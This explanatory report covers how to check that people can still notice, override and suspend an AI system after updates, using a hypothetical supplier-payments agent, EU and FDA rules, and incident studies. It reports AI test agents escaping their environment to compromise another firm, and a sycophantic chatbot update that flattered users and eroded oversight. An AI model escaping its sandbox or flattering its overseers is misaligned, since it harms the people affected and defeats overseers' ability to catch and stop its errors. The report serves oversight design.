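# Checking That People Can Still Override and Suspend an AI System After Its Behaviour Changes

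## What is being verified, and how a change in behaviour can undo it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations rely on it for systems that screen job applicants, read medical scans, write software or move money. Stepping in can mean rejecting a single output or shutting the whole system down. Both require a working switch and someone who realises that something is wrong, knows what the switch will do, and has permission to use it. If a check confirms all this, the result applies to the system as it behaved on the day of the check.

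A behaviour change is a difference in what a system does in the same kind of situation, or in which situations it acts at all, whatever the cause. A new model can cause one, but so can a rewritten prompt, an added tool, fresh data or a different setting. None of these has to alter the stop button or the list of responsible people, so the paperwork can look the same before and after. The check must therefore establish whether the people on the list can still stop the system.

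In a hypothetical company, an AI agent pays the suppliers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, here the company's accounts and its bank.) The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and sends the transfer. One clerk supervises it from a screen that lists the pending payments, each with a short explanation from the agent. She can reject any payment or press a button to stop the agent.

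### Stopping one action, stopping the system

A person overrides the system by rejecting, correcting or reversing one of its outputs or actions, as the clerk does when she strikes a payment off the list. An interruption halts the system in the middle of its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a wider standard for agents, called interruptibility, which requires that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

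Suspension takes the system, or one of its functions, out of use until someone with authority allows it back. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a large suspension in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody, and full access returned only on July 1. The suspension worked, but it cut off far more people than the order covered.

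Authority is the recognised power to override or suspend the agent without first getting permission. A clerk who has to phone the finance director before pressing the button lacks that authority, even though she has access to the button.

A safe state is a condition in which the halted system, and whatever it had already set in motion, does no further harm. The effects already in motion are harder to deal with. If the clerk stops the agent halfway through a batch of forty payments, some transfers are already with the bank and will go through, and if the agent kept no record of them, it may pay the same suppliers again on restart. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary, as well as halting it. That may be the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work), the company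 that runs the platform, or both. The provider, which supplies the AI system, may be a separate organisation.

People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that this makes regulation worse. They start from the management literature, where control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight is the monitoring of what others do. Control operates before or during an event to prevent failures. Oversight mostly happens afterwards, or at the policy level, to detect and repair failures and give people reasons to avoid more. Manheim and Homewood use the term "active oversight" for an intermediate case, in which a person watches live and can intervene. They point out that active oversight can't prevent failures unless the person has some means of control.

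In the payments office, the screen gives the clerk oversight and the button gives her control. The distinction matters when checking an update because either can fail while the other still works. An accountant who reviews the payments at the end of each month has oversight of the agent but has not prevented any wrong transfers.

### The five steps of an override

For an override or a suspension to succeed, the following has to happen.

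1. The overseer notices the problem. (The overseer is the person assigned to watch the system and intervene, and is often also its user.)
2. The overseer judges it correctly.
3. The overseer has the authority to act.
4. The overseer acts in time.
5. The system halts in a safe state.

If any one step fails, the whole process fails, however well the others work. As an illustration, if each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would work together in 0.9⁵ of cases, or about 59 per cent. An overseer who looked dependable at every step would still fail in about two emergencies out of five. Independence is also a generous assumption for updates, since one update can weaken several steps at once.

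Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. His shirt began to tighten around his throat. Stopping the escalator should have been easy, because the stop button was marked and anyone present had the right to press it. An inspection that morning would have found nothing wrong with the button. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes and two of them briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

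With AI agents, the first step can fail at the organisation that runs them. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Any ability OpenAI had to stop the agents was of little use until it knew they were the attackers.

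From cases like these Perez concludes that stopping is an institutional practice rather than a switch. It depends on what can be interrupted, who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He also looked for stops in a collection of some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded under a fixed protocol. About eighty per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained contained no stop, but this is not a failure rate, because a collection of harms will tend to miss cases where somebody stopped the system early enough to prevent harm. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, such as the authority to act, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. A checker has reason to look for both kinds of gap in an agent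 that pays suppliers, since it can do economic harm.

### What the overseer must have

The five steps describe an event, whereas Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe the person overseeing the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they hold that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button fails this test, and so does an office that ignores the overseer's objections as a matter of course. Sterz and colleagues call such things pseudo-options.
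- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. It need not be perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it. So does a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone else's interests.

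The fourth condition has no counterpart among the five steps, which presuppose a willing overseer, and a checker can easily miss it. Sterz and colleagues describe how ordinary office arrangements weaken it. An overseer who also uses the system may face a conflict of roles, as our clerk would if her manager judged her by the number of invoices paid each day. A duty to file a report after every override can also weaken the condition, because people who doubt they could justify an override may let a bad output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the four conditions and adds that designers may be unable to keep ill-intentioned people out of the role, but can make suitable intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

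All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a tool that ranks university applicants need different amounts. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. Meaningful human control, which has its own theories, means that a system's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to people who understand it and can take responsibility for it.

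The more recent framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it, so a colleague who happens to glance at the screen does not count. Overseers work in a loop in which they monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then check the effect of the intervention.

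Gaube and colleagues also break monitoring and intervention into preconditions that closely match the five steps. The right information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then be able to act, which includes having the authority, and the intervention must be feasible in the situation. Their definition measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Just after an update, there is no record of this effect, so a checker who does not want to wait for harm to occur has to examine the steps instead.

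### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts much of this into law for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14(4) the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
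- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a system puts out;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, regards (d) and (e) as the abilities that determine how much human oversight there is. The escalator case makes that ranking seem doubtful, because (e) was in place and did not help. In Sterz and colleagues' analysis, (a) and (c) correspond to epistemic access, (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control, and (b) to a mix of epistemic access and self-control. They find the list loosely assembled, with a very concrete button next to a very vague duty of understanding,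 and note that it covers the system's output but not its input. For our clerk, the input is the invoice. If she sees only the agent's account of it, she may interpret that account correctly and still approve a wrong payment.

Article 14(4) barely covers two of the five steps. It contains no measure of time, and the requirement that overseers have the necessary authority is in Article 26(2), which also covers their competence, training and support. Perez adds that the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

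Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU product laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, regardless of when the technical standards are ready. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, education, creditworthiness and critical infrastructure, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Paying a company's suppliers does not obviously fall into any of these areas, so Article 14 would probably not bind the invented company even in 2028, though the five abilities are still a reasonable checklist for it.

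### The update

Now the provider of the payments agent releases an update. The new version works faster, can delegate parts of the job to other agents, makes its mistakes on different invoices from before, and gives more fluent explanations. The stop button has not changed and is still wired to the same agent, and the clerk is the same.

Manheim and Homewood describe how supervision can lapse in this way while its mechanisms stay intact. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger who can take the wheel in heavy rain. That arrangement fails once the service starts carrying unaccompanied children, even though the car has not changed. Manheim and Homewood conclude that operators must reassess oversight whenever a system's use changes, and the same reasoning applies when the system itself changes.

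Each of the four changes in the payments agent bears on a particular step.

The greater speed may keep the clerk from acting in time, because a payment that used to wait on the screen for some minutes may now reach the bank before the clerk has read the line. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a possible loss of causal power, because nobody may be able to use an option that is open for only a split second.

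The clerk may not notice the new version's errors, because they differ from the old version's. Over the months she has built a mental model of what the agent will do and where it tends to fail. If the old version made mistakes on badly scanned invoices, she will have learned to open those and let the clean ones pass, but the new version may make mistakes on the clean ones.

The more fluent explanations could make her less likely to judge correctly, because a well-phrased reason for a wrong payment may persuade her when a clumsy one would have made her look again.

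Delegation threatens the safe halt because the button stops only the agent it belongs to, and the other agents may keep making payments. Perez describes this as a general problem with agents, where a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents, and lists their interaction with subagents among the obstacles to oversight. Delegation can also affect the remaining step, authority. If one of the other agents runs on another company's platform, the clerk may have no recognised power to stop it, even if she quickly sees what it is doing.

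## Deciding which changes call for a new check

The deployer could see the update to the payments agent coming because it was a release, but many behaviour changes happen without warning. Someone at the deployer has to know where changes can come from and how to detect unannounced ones. They also need a rule for deciding which changes require checking again that the clerk can still stop the agent, because a full check after every edit would cost too much.

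### Where changes come from

The obvious source of changed behaviour is a new set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even routine retraining can matter. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical retailer that retrains its tool for ranking job applicants on the latest twelve months of applications. The tool's performance may then shift slightly between demographic groups.

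Changing a system's prompts or settings can change its behaviour even if the model weights stay the same. In another version of Schnurr's example, the retailer uses the vendor's configuration screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data are unchanged, but the risks may differ.

New tools and permissions widen what a system can do. If the payments agent gains permission to edit suppliers' bank details, a mistake that used to misdirect one transfer can misdirect every later transfer to that supplier. Memory changes behaviour more slowly. An agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions may act differently in its sixth month than on its first day, even though its version number hasn't changed.

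Inputs drift too. Suppliers move to a new invoice format, say, and the agent starts to meet documents unlike those it handled during testing.

Some changes come from a company that the deployer has never dealt with. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, many medical products rely on AI from another company, which may update it after the product's release. The EU AI Act does little to make such changes visible because, according to Schnurr, it largely doesn't specify how companies along the supply chain should tell each other about modifications.

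Finally, users start using the system for new tasks. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. People in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and some then use it to compare candidates. The assistant is now part of the hiring process, although nobody decided to use it for that.

### Detecting a change

The most direct method is to keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it on every version. For the payments agent, this could be 200 old invoices with known right answers. Because the invoices stay the same, a difference in the results points to a difference in the agent. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so each invoice needs several runs. A deployer that doesn't control the model can also run the set every morning, which may catch an unannounced update before the agent pays anyone.

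A fixed set of test invoices will usually miss rare failures. If the new version goes wrong on one invoice in a thousand, 200 invoices drawn at random have only an 18 per cent chance of including such a case (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The set also can't reveal drifting inputs, because its invoices stay the same. A total score can hide a change as well. Two versions may both get 190 invoices right but fail on a different ten, which is why some testers also measure an update's compatibility with the old version. The clerk takes no part in the test, so even a perfect result doesn't show whether she would notice an error.

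In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of the work while the old one does the rest. This tests the new version with real invoices and real overseers, and limits the damage if something goes wrong. But rare errors can take a long time to appear. If the agent makes 400 payments a day and the new version gets five per cent of them, it handles twenty a day, and a one-in-a-thousand error will turn up about once in fifty days. A small release can also make oversight look more effective than it is, because a clerk who keeps up easily with twenty fast payments a day may not keep up with 400.

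After the release, the deployer continues to record how often the agent acts, which accounts and tools it uses, and how often people override it. This monitoring is the main way to detect accumulated memory, drifting inputs and new work, since none of them comes with a release that somebody could test. However, it detects a change only after the agent has acted on it, when it may be too late to reverse some of the payments.

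Override frequency is also easy to misread. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a week, of which 30 are wrong, and the clerk stops 24 of the wrong ones. After an update, she stops only 8. The agent may now make only 10 mistakes, of which she still catches four in five, or it may still make 30 but she finds its new explanations convincing, so 22 wrong payments go out each week instead of 6. Because the override count is the same in both cases, a second person has to examine a sample of the payments the clerk let through to tell which happened.

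### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, even though it had used test sets, a trial on a few users and monitoring. The new version was sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

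The update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. In this stage of training, reward signals score the model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

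Before the launch, OpenAI ran test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In-house experts talked to the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

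The new model did well on the test sets, and users seemed to like it. Some experts said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

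OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for roughly five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

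The company wrote both accounts. In the first, published soon after the event, it attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, it added the combined effect of the changes and its decision to overrule experts. The second account is more useful to a checker because it describes a failure in the release decision as well as in the training.

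The A/B test was misleading here. Flattery tends to raise approval, so the fault OpenAI needed to find could improve the figures it was watching. Override frequency can mislead in the same way. If the payments agent became sycophantic, it might praise the clerk's judgement whenever she approved a payment. She might then override the agent less often, and the drop would look like progress.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. An organisation whose staff used ChatGPT at work would have had no reason to run a check that weekend. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. The Sunday-night repair also changed ChatGPT's behaviour, and a deployer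 should treat such an emergency fix as a reason for another check.

### When a change reopens approval in the European Union

Some systems need approval before release, so the law has to specify which later changes require new approval. Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

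Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Schnurr adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A deployer that makes a substantial modification legally becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

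On paper, the definition covers an update that leaves accuracy intact but weakens people's ability to intervene. The relevant requirements include human oversight under Article 14, so an update that made a high-risk system too fast to interrupt would affect compliance even if every output stayed correct. Schnurr's list of changes that may alter a system's risks also includes changes to human oversight arrangements, along with changes to the model, the surrounding system and the safeguards.

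In practice the provider could easily miss a change that makes intervention harder. Somebody has to notice the difficulty, and the definition sets no threshold for how much harder is too much. Schnurr's proposed criteria for official guidance cover new functions, performance, and qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability, but do not mention the ability to override. A change that left the clerk without authority over a new subagent might also not count as a substantial modification, because authority is covered by Article 26, which is not among the requirements that Article 3(23) refers to.

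Schnurr's hospital example shows how approving each system separately can miss a loss of oversight. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm when they deteriorate, using a tighter threshold for those A rated high-risk. A's provider recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A plan declared in advance covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But C now receives scores calibrated differently from those used in its validation, so its performance may suffer even though C itself has not changed. If A rates fewer patients as high-risk, C's alarms could come later and leave nurses less time to act.

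Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr reported in June 2026 that they were in preparation, and the Commission appears not to have published a draft by early October. The test is different for high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply. According to Legal 500, these systems generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. A deployer could therefore edit an old system's prompts for years before anyone had to assess its oversight under the Act.

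### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The current rules, in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also cover labelling and the cases in which a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

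According to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. Any change outside the plan that would normally need FDA review still needs it.

Such a plan would reveal a loss of human intervention only if the manufacturer included a test that could detect it. For example, the protocol for a tool that flags suspicious scans might accept any retrained version that finds as many tumours as before with no more false alarms. A version that flagged the same scans but described them in more confident language would pass, even if radiologists stopped disagreeing with it. A protocol that had radiologists read some wrongly flagged scans could reveal the problem. The plan improves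 on the European definition because it can set a test and a pass mark beforehand. But the manufacturer has to think of the right test before the change exists, and OpenAI's release process shows how a thorough set of tests can omit a necessary one.

The approach is spreading. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has posted guidance meant to harmonise such plans for software.

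Generative AI fits the plans less well because much more of the product can change. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper says that these devices can change through their prompts, retrieval methods, guardrails, orchestration and user interfaces as well as the underlying model. This list is more useful to a checker than one limited to retraining, because an interface change can hide a warning from the overseer without affecting accuracy. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that this monitoring may have to include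 the foundation model underlying the manufacturer's own. The discussion paper is not policy, and comments are open until 19 October.

### From the change to the test

Under either regime, deployers must still decide for themselves what to test. The table below lists the steps of an override that each kind of change is most likely to threaten. It is a starting point, since a change can also damage steps not listed in its row. Deployers should test the override before releasing a planned change, and as soon as monitoring detects an unplanned one.

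| Kind of change | Steps most at risk | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Noticing, judging | Rerun the fixed cases, then plant errors typical of the new version and see whether overseers find them |
| Edited prompt, setting or guardrail | Noticing, judging | Rerun the fixed cases and show overseers the new explanations for some wrong outputs |
| New tool or permission | Acting in time, safe halt | Stop the system while it is using the tool, then look for effects that continue |
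| Delegation to other agents | Authority, safe halt | Confirm who may stop each agent, then stop the main one and count those still running |
| Higher speed or volume | Acting in time | Measure at full load how long an action stays open to rejection and how long overseers need |
| Accumulated memory | Noticing, judging | Run the same cases with the stored memory and with none |
| Drifting inputs | Noticing | Have a second person examine a recent sample, including outputs that the overseer accepted |
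| Provider's unannounced update | Any | Treat an unexplained shift in the daily test cases as new weights |
| New work from users | Judging, authority | Write cases for the new task and confirm that the overseer understands it and may stop it |
| New screen, staffing or alarm rule | Noticing, authority, acting in time | Run a full drill with the people on duty, even if the AI system is the same |

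The last row is easy to forget because the system itself has not changed. If the payments screen starts to show only transfers above €500, the clerk can no longer see most of the agent's work, even though the agent may be as accurate as before.

### Retesting less than everything

If every change called for every test, updates would all but stop. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and each combined many small adjustments. Schnurr warns that too broad a reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems at all. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, and companies like these gain from light retesting. The objection is sound all the same, because a security fix that waits weeks for a drill leaves the system exposed in the meantime. (Militaries face a similar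 problem with retesting weapons.)

The usual answer is impact analysis. Before testing, someone works out which parts of the system the change can affect, and the testers repeat only the tests that concern those parts. European product law already allows this. Schnurr cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules, under which even a substantial modification does not require new tests for aspects it leaves unaffected. For example, if the payments provider corrects a spelling mistake on the login page, the result of last month's stop drill is still valid.

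Impact analysis works well when an engineer can trace what a change touches, such as the accounts that a new permission opens. Nobody can tell from a new set of weights which behaviours it will alter, so a claim that an update leaves some behaviour unaffected needs testing too. For new weights, impact analysis can therefore justify skipping the check of who holds authority, but not the tests of noticing and judging.

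Impact analysis also fails when changes interact. OpenAI tested many of its adjustments separately, and those that led to the sycophancy had each looked like an improvement. In the hospital, an analysis of System A alone would not have covered System C's alarms. Testers therefore have to run the combined version together with whatever depends on its output, even if each change seemed harmless. When a provider updates a model without telling anyone, the deployer has nothing to analyse until its own test cases or monitoring show a difference.

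Small changes can also add up. Suppose the clerk has ten minutes to reject a payment, and the company skips the timing test whenever an update shortens that time by no more than a tenth. Ten updates that each cut it by a tenth would leave her about three and a half minutes (10 × 0.9¹⁰) without triggering a test. Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though he notes the extra burden on companies. For the clerk's deadline, a less burdensome safeguard is to compare each version with the last one that passed a full check, rather than with the version just before it. The second update would then trigger the timing test, because it would leave her just over eight minutes.

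## Checking who may override or suspend the system

A check of who may override or suspend the system can start from the list of responsible people and the agent's log, which most deployers already have. The list usually dates from before the update, so the checker uses the log to compare it with what the agent does now. The checker then finds out whether the people on the list can use their powers in practice.

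### Listing the decisions

The checker first lists every decision the changed system makes without waiting for a person. The system's log is a better source for this than the provider's description, because it records what the system did, including work nobody planned to give it. The system's permissions are a second source, since they include things it could do but hasn't done yet. If an action appears in the log only after the update, the list of responsible people probably doesn't cover it.

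The list should also include decisions not to act. When an agent chooses which payments to flag for the clerk, she will probably never open the ones it decides not to flag.

Beside each decision, the checker writes who may override a single case, who may suspend the whole function, and who stands in for each of them when they are away. The entries should name people rather than departments, because a person has to carry out the override or suspension. For the payments agent, the result might look like this.

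| Decision after the update | May override one case | May suspend the function | Nights and weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice that matches its order | Clerk | Clerk | Nobody |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Nobody | IT administrator | IT administrator on call |
| Hand a batch to another company's agent | Nobody | The other company | Unknown |
| Hold back a doubtful invoice | Clerk or purchasing manager | Clerk | Nobody |
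| Choose which payments to flag | Nobody | Clerk | Nobody |

Nobody has the authority to reject a change of bank details, because the old version couldn't make one. The first row became incomplete when the faster agent started working through the weekend. Two people, the clerk and the purchasing manager, are assigned to the doubtful invoices, and if each waits for the other, neither will act.

A list of names omits how much evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts, both of which Perez considers part of any power to stop. If the company lets the clerk suspend the agent only after "confirmed fraud", she has to wait for an investigation, whereas she can act at once if a payment she can't explain is enough. The rule should also cover the supplier who phones to say his bank details are wrong, since he may know about the fault before she does.

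Perez also lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the hardware and the power supply. Different firms usually run the program and the model. In the payments office, the clerk's button stops the program, but only the model's host can switch off the model, and only the bank can hold a transfer it has already received. The checker therefore needs a contact at each firm and should read the contracts to see whether that contact must act on the clerk's request.

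### The unannounced exercise

A complete list shows that people have formal authority to override or suspend the system. The deployer can test whether they are able to use that authority by running an unannounced exercise.

1. The exercise leader picks a decision from the list, preferably one that the update added, and a time outside office hours. Only the leader and one observer, who can call the exercise off, know the date.
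2. The leader plants a harmless fault, such as a €50 payment to an account the company itself owns, for an invoice that doesn't exist.
3. The usual alert goes to the person on the list. On another occasion, the leader waits until that person is on leave, so that the deputy has to act.
4. Whoever responds must suspend the function with their own login and without asking permission.
5. The observer notes the time of the alert, the first look, the login, the decision and the suspension, along with every phone call.

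Participants can call someone for information during the exercise. If they call for permission, the exercise has failed, even if they get an answer within a minute, because on another night there may be nobody to answer.

Access rights are easy to get wrong. The deputy's login may have expired, or may let him view payments but not stop them. Running the exercise on a copy of the system is safer, but the copy may have different access rights from the live version. The observer should at least confirm that the same login works on both. The technical halt tests cover whether the agent then halts in a safe state.

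Penalties for stopping work are harder to observe because they may come weeks later. The observer can look up earlier suspensions and ask what happened to the people who ordered them, such as whether the late payments counted against the clerk's monthly target or whether she had to write a report she could have avoided by letting the payment go. It is also worth running one exercise with a false alarm. If her manager blames her for the lost evening, she will probably wait for proof next time, and she has little real authority if she can use it safely only when she turns out to be right.

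Passing such an exercise proves less than failing it. An overseer who would fail in one emergency out of five would still pass three independent exercises in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Few companies will run enough exercises to measure reliability, so the exercises are mainly useful for finding specific faults, such as the expired login.

### Missing stops in 1,213 incidents

Perez's incident study gives some idea of how often people lack the authority to stop an AI system. He set aside 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, to develop his coding scheme. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then separately coded the other 1,400 for whether the AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental,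 which left 1,213.

The system was not stopped in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent of those retained. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it and didn't, as on the escalator in Somerville. In the other 632, about 52 per cent of all retained incidents, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had a usable way to stop the system. No incident was coded as one where a stop was impossible even in principle.

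Of those 632 cases, 506 lacked a legal or institutional authority to carry out the stop, and 126 lacked the technology. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions although critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it. A list of decisions and names is meant to reveal this kind of gap, while an exercise is more likely to reveal the kind found in the 340 cases.

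The result is less useful for agents. Only 35 of the 632 cases involved autonomous systems, and in 30 of those the missing element was technology rather than authority. Most of the 30 were vehicles and robots, and just six were software agents. Where the harm was economic, authority was missing in 92 per cent of cases. An agent that pays suppliers is both autonomous and capable of economic harm, so the first breakdown suggests it would lack the technology and the second suggests it would lack the authority. Six software agents are far too few to show which is more likely.

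The split between legal and technical gaps is also the weakest part of the coding. Perez has no figure for how often the two models agreed on it. He made it a rule to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, even though his coding scheme also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to the screening problem would call many of these cases technical gaps.

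Other parts of the coding are uncertain too. The models agreed about what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed about whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were hard, and changed the coding of five. He set the rules for resolving disagreements after looking at a preview of 200 incidents. But the overall pattern was the same when he used only the incidents on which the models agreed. That supports the claim that missing authority is common, but the exact figure of 80 per cent for legal gaps is less reliable.

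### Provider, deployer and state in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build in a means of stopping it, and the deployer must give its overseers the authority to stop it. Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to suspend use of the system when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider and the public authority that supervises such systems.

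"Reason to consider" is a low threshold, so a company that let its staff suspend a high-risk system only after confirmed harm would wait longer than the Act allows. The duty falls on the organisation, and Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when use may resume. The deployer has to settle the first two points in its own list, and its rules for resuming use should cover the third. Article 26 is among the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so the duty to suspend will not apply before December 2027.

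The state can also intervene, but more slowly. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the supervising authority can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days, and must act itself if the operator doesn't. An agent that makes 400 payments a day would make 6,000 in fifteen working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but no public authority may use the built-in stop button. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which would affect every deployer that relies on it.

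Few other laws go this far. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest about who is responsible. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

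### California's order and report

The United States has no AI law that lets an authority halt a running system. California has come closest to proposing a detailed one. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that sped up the state's work on independent AI auditors but gave nobody the power to use an emergency shutoff. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the proposals then under consideration included requiring companies to develop such a shutoff for frontier models, the most capable AI models.

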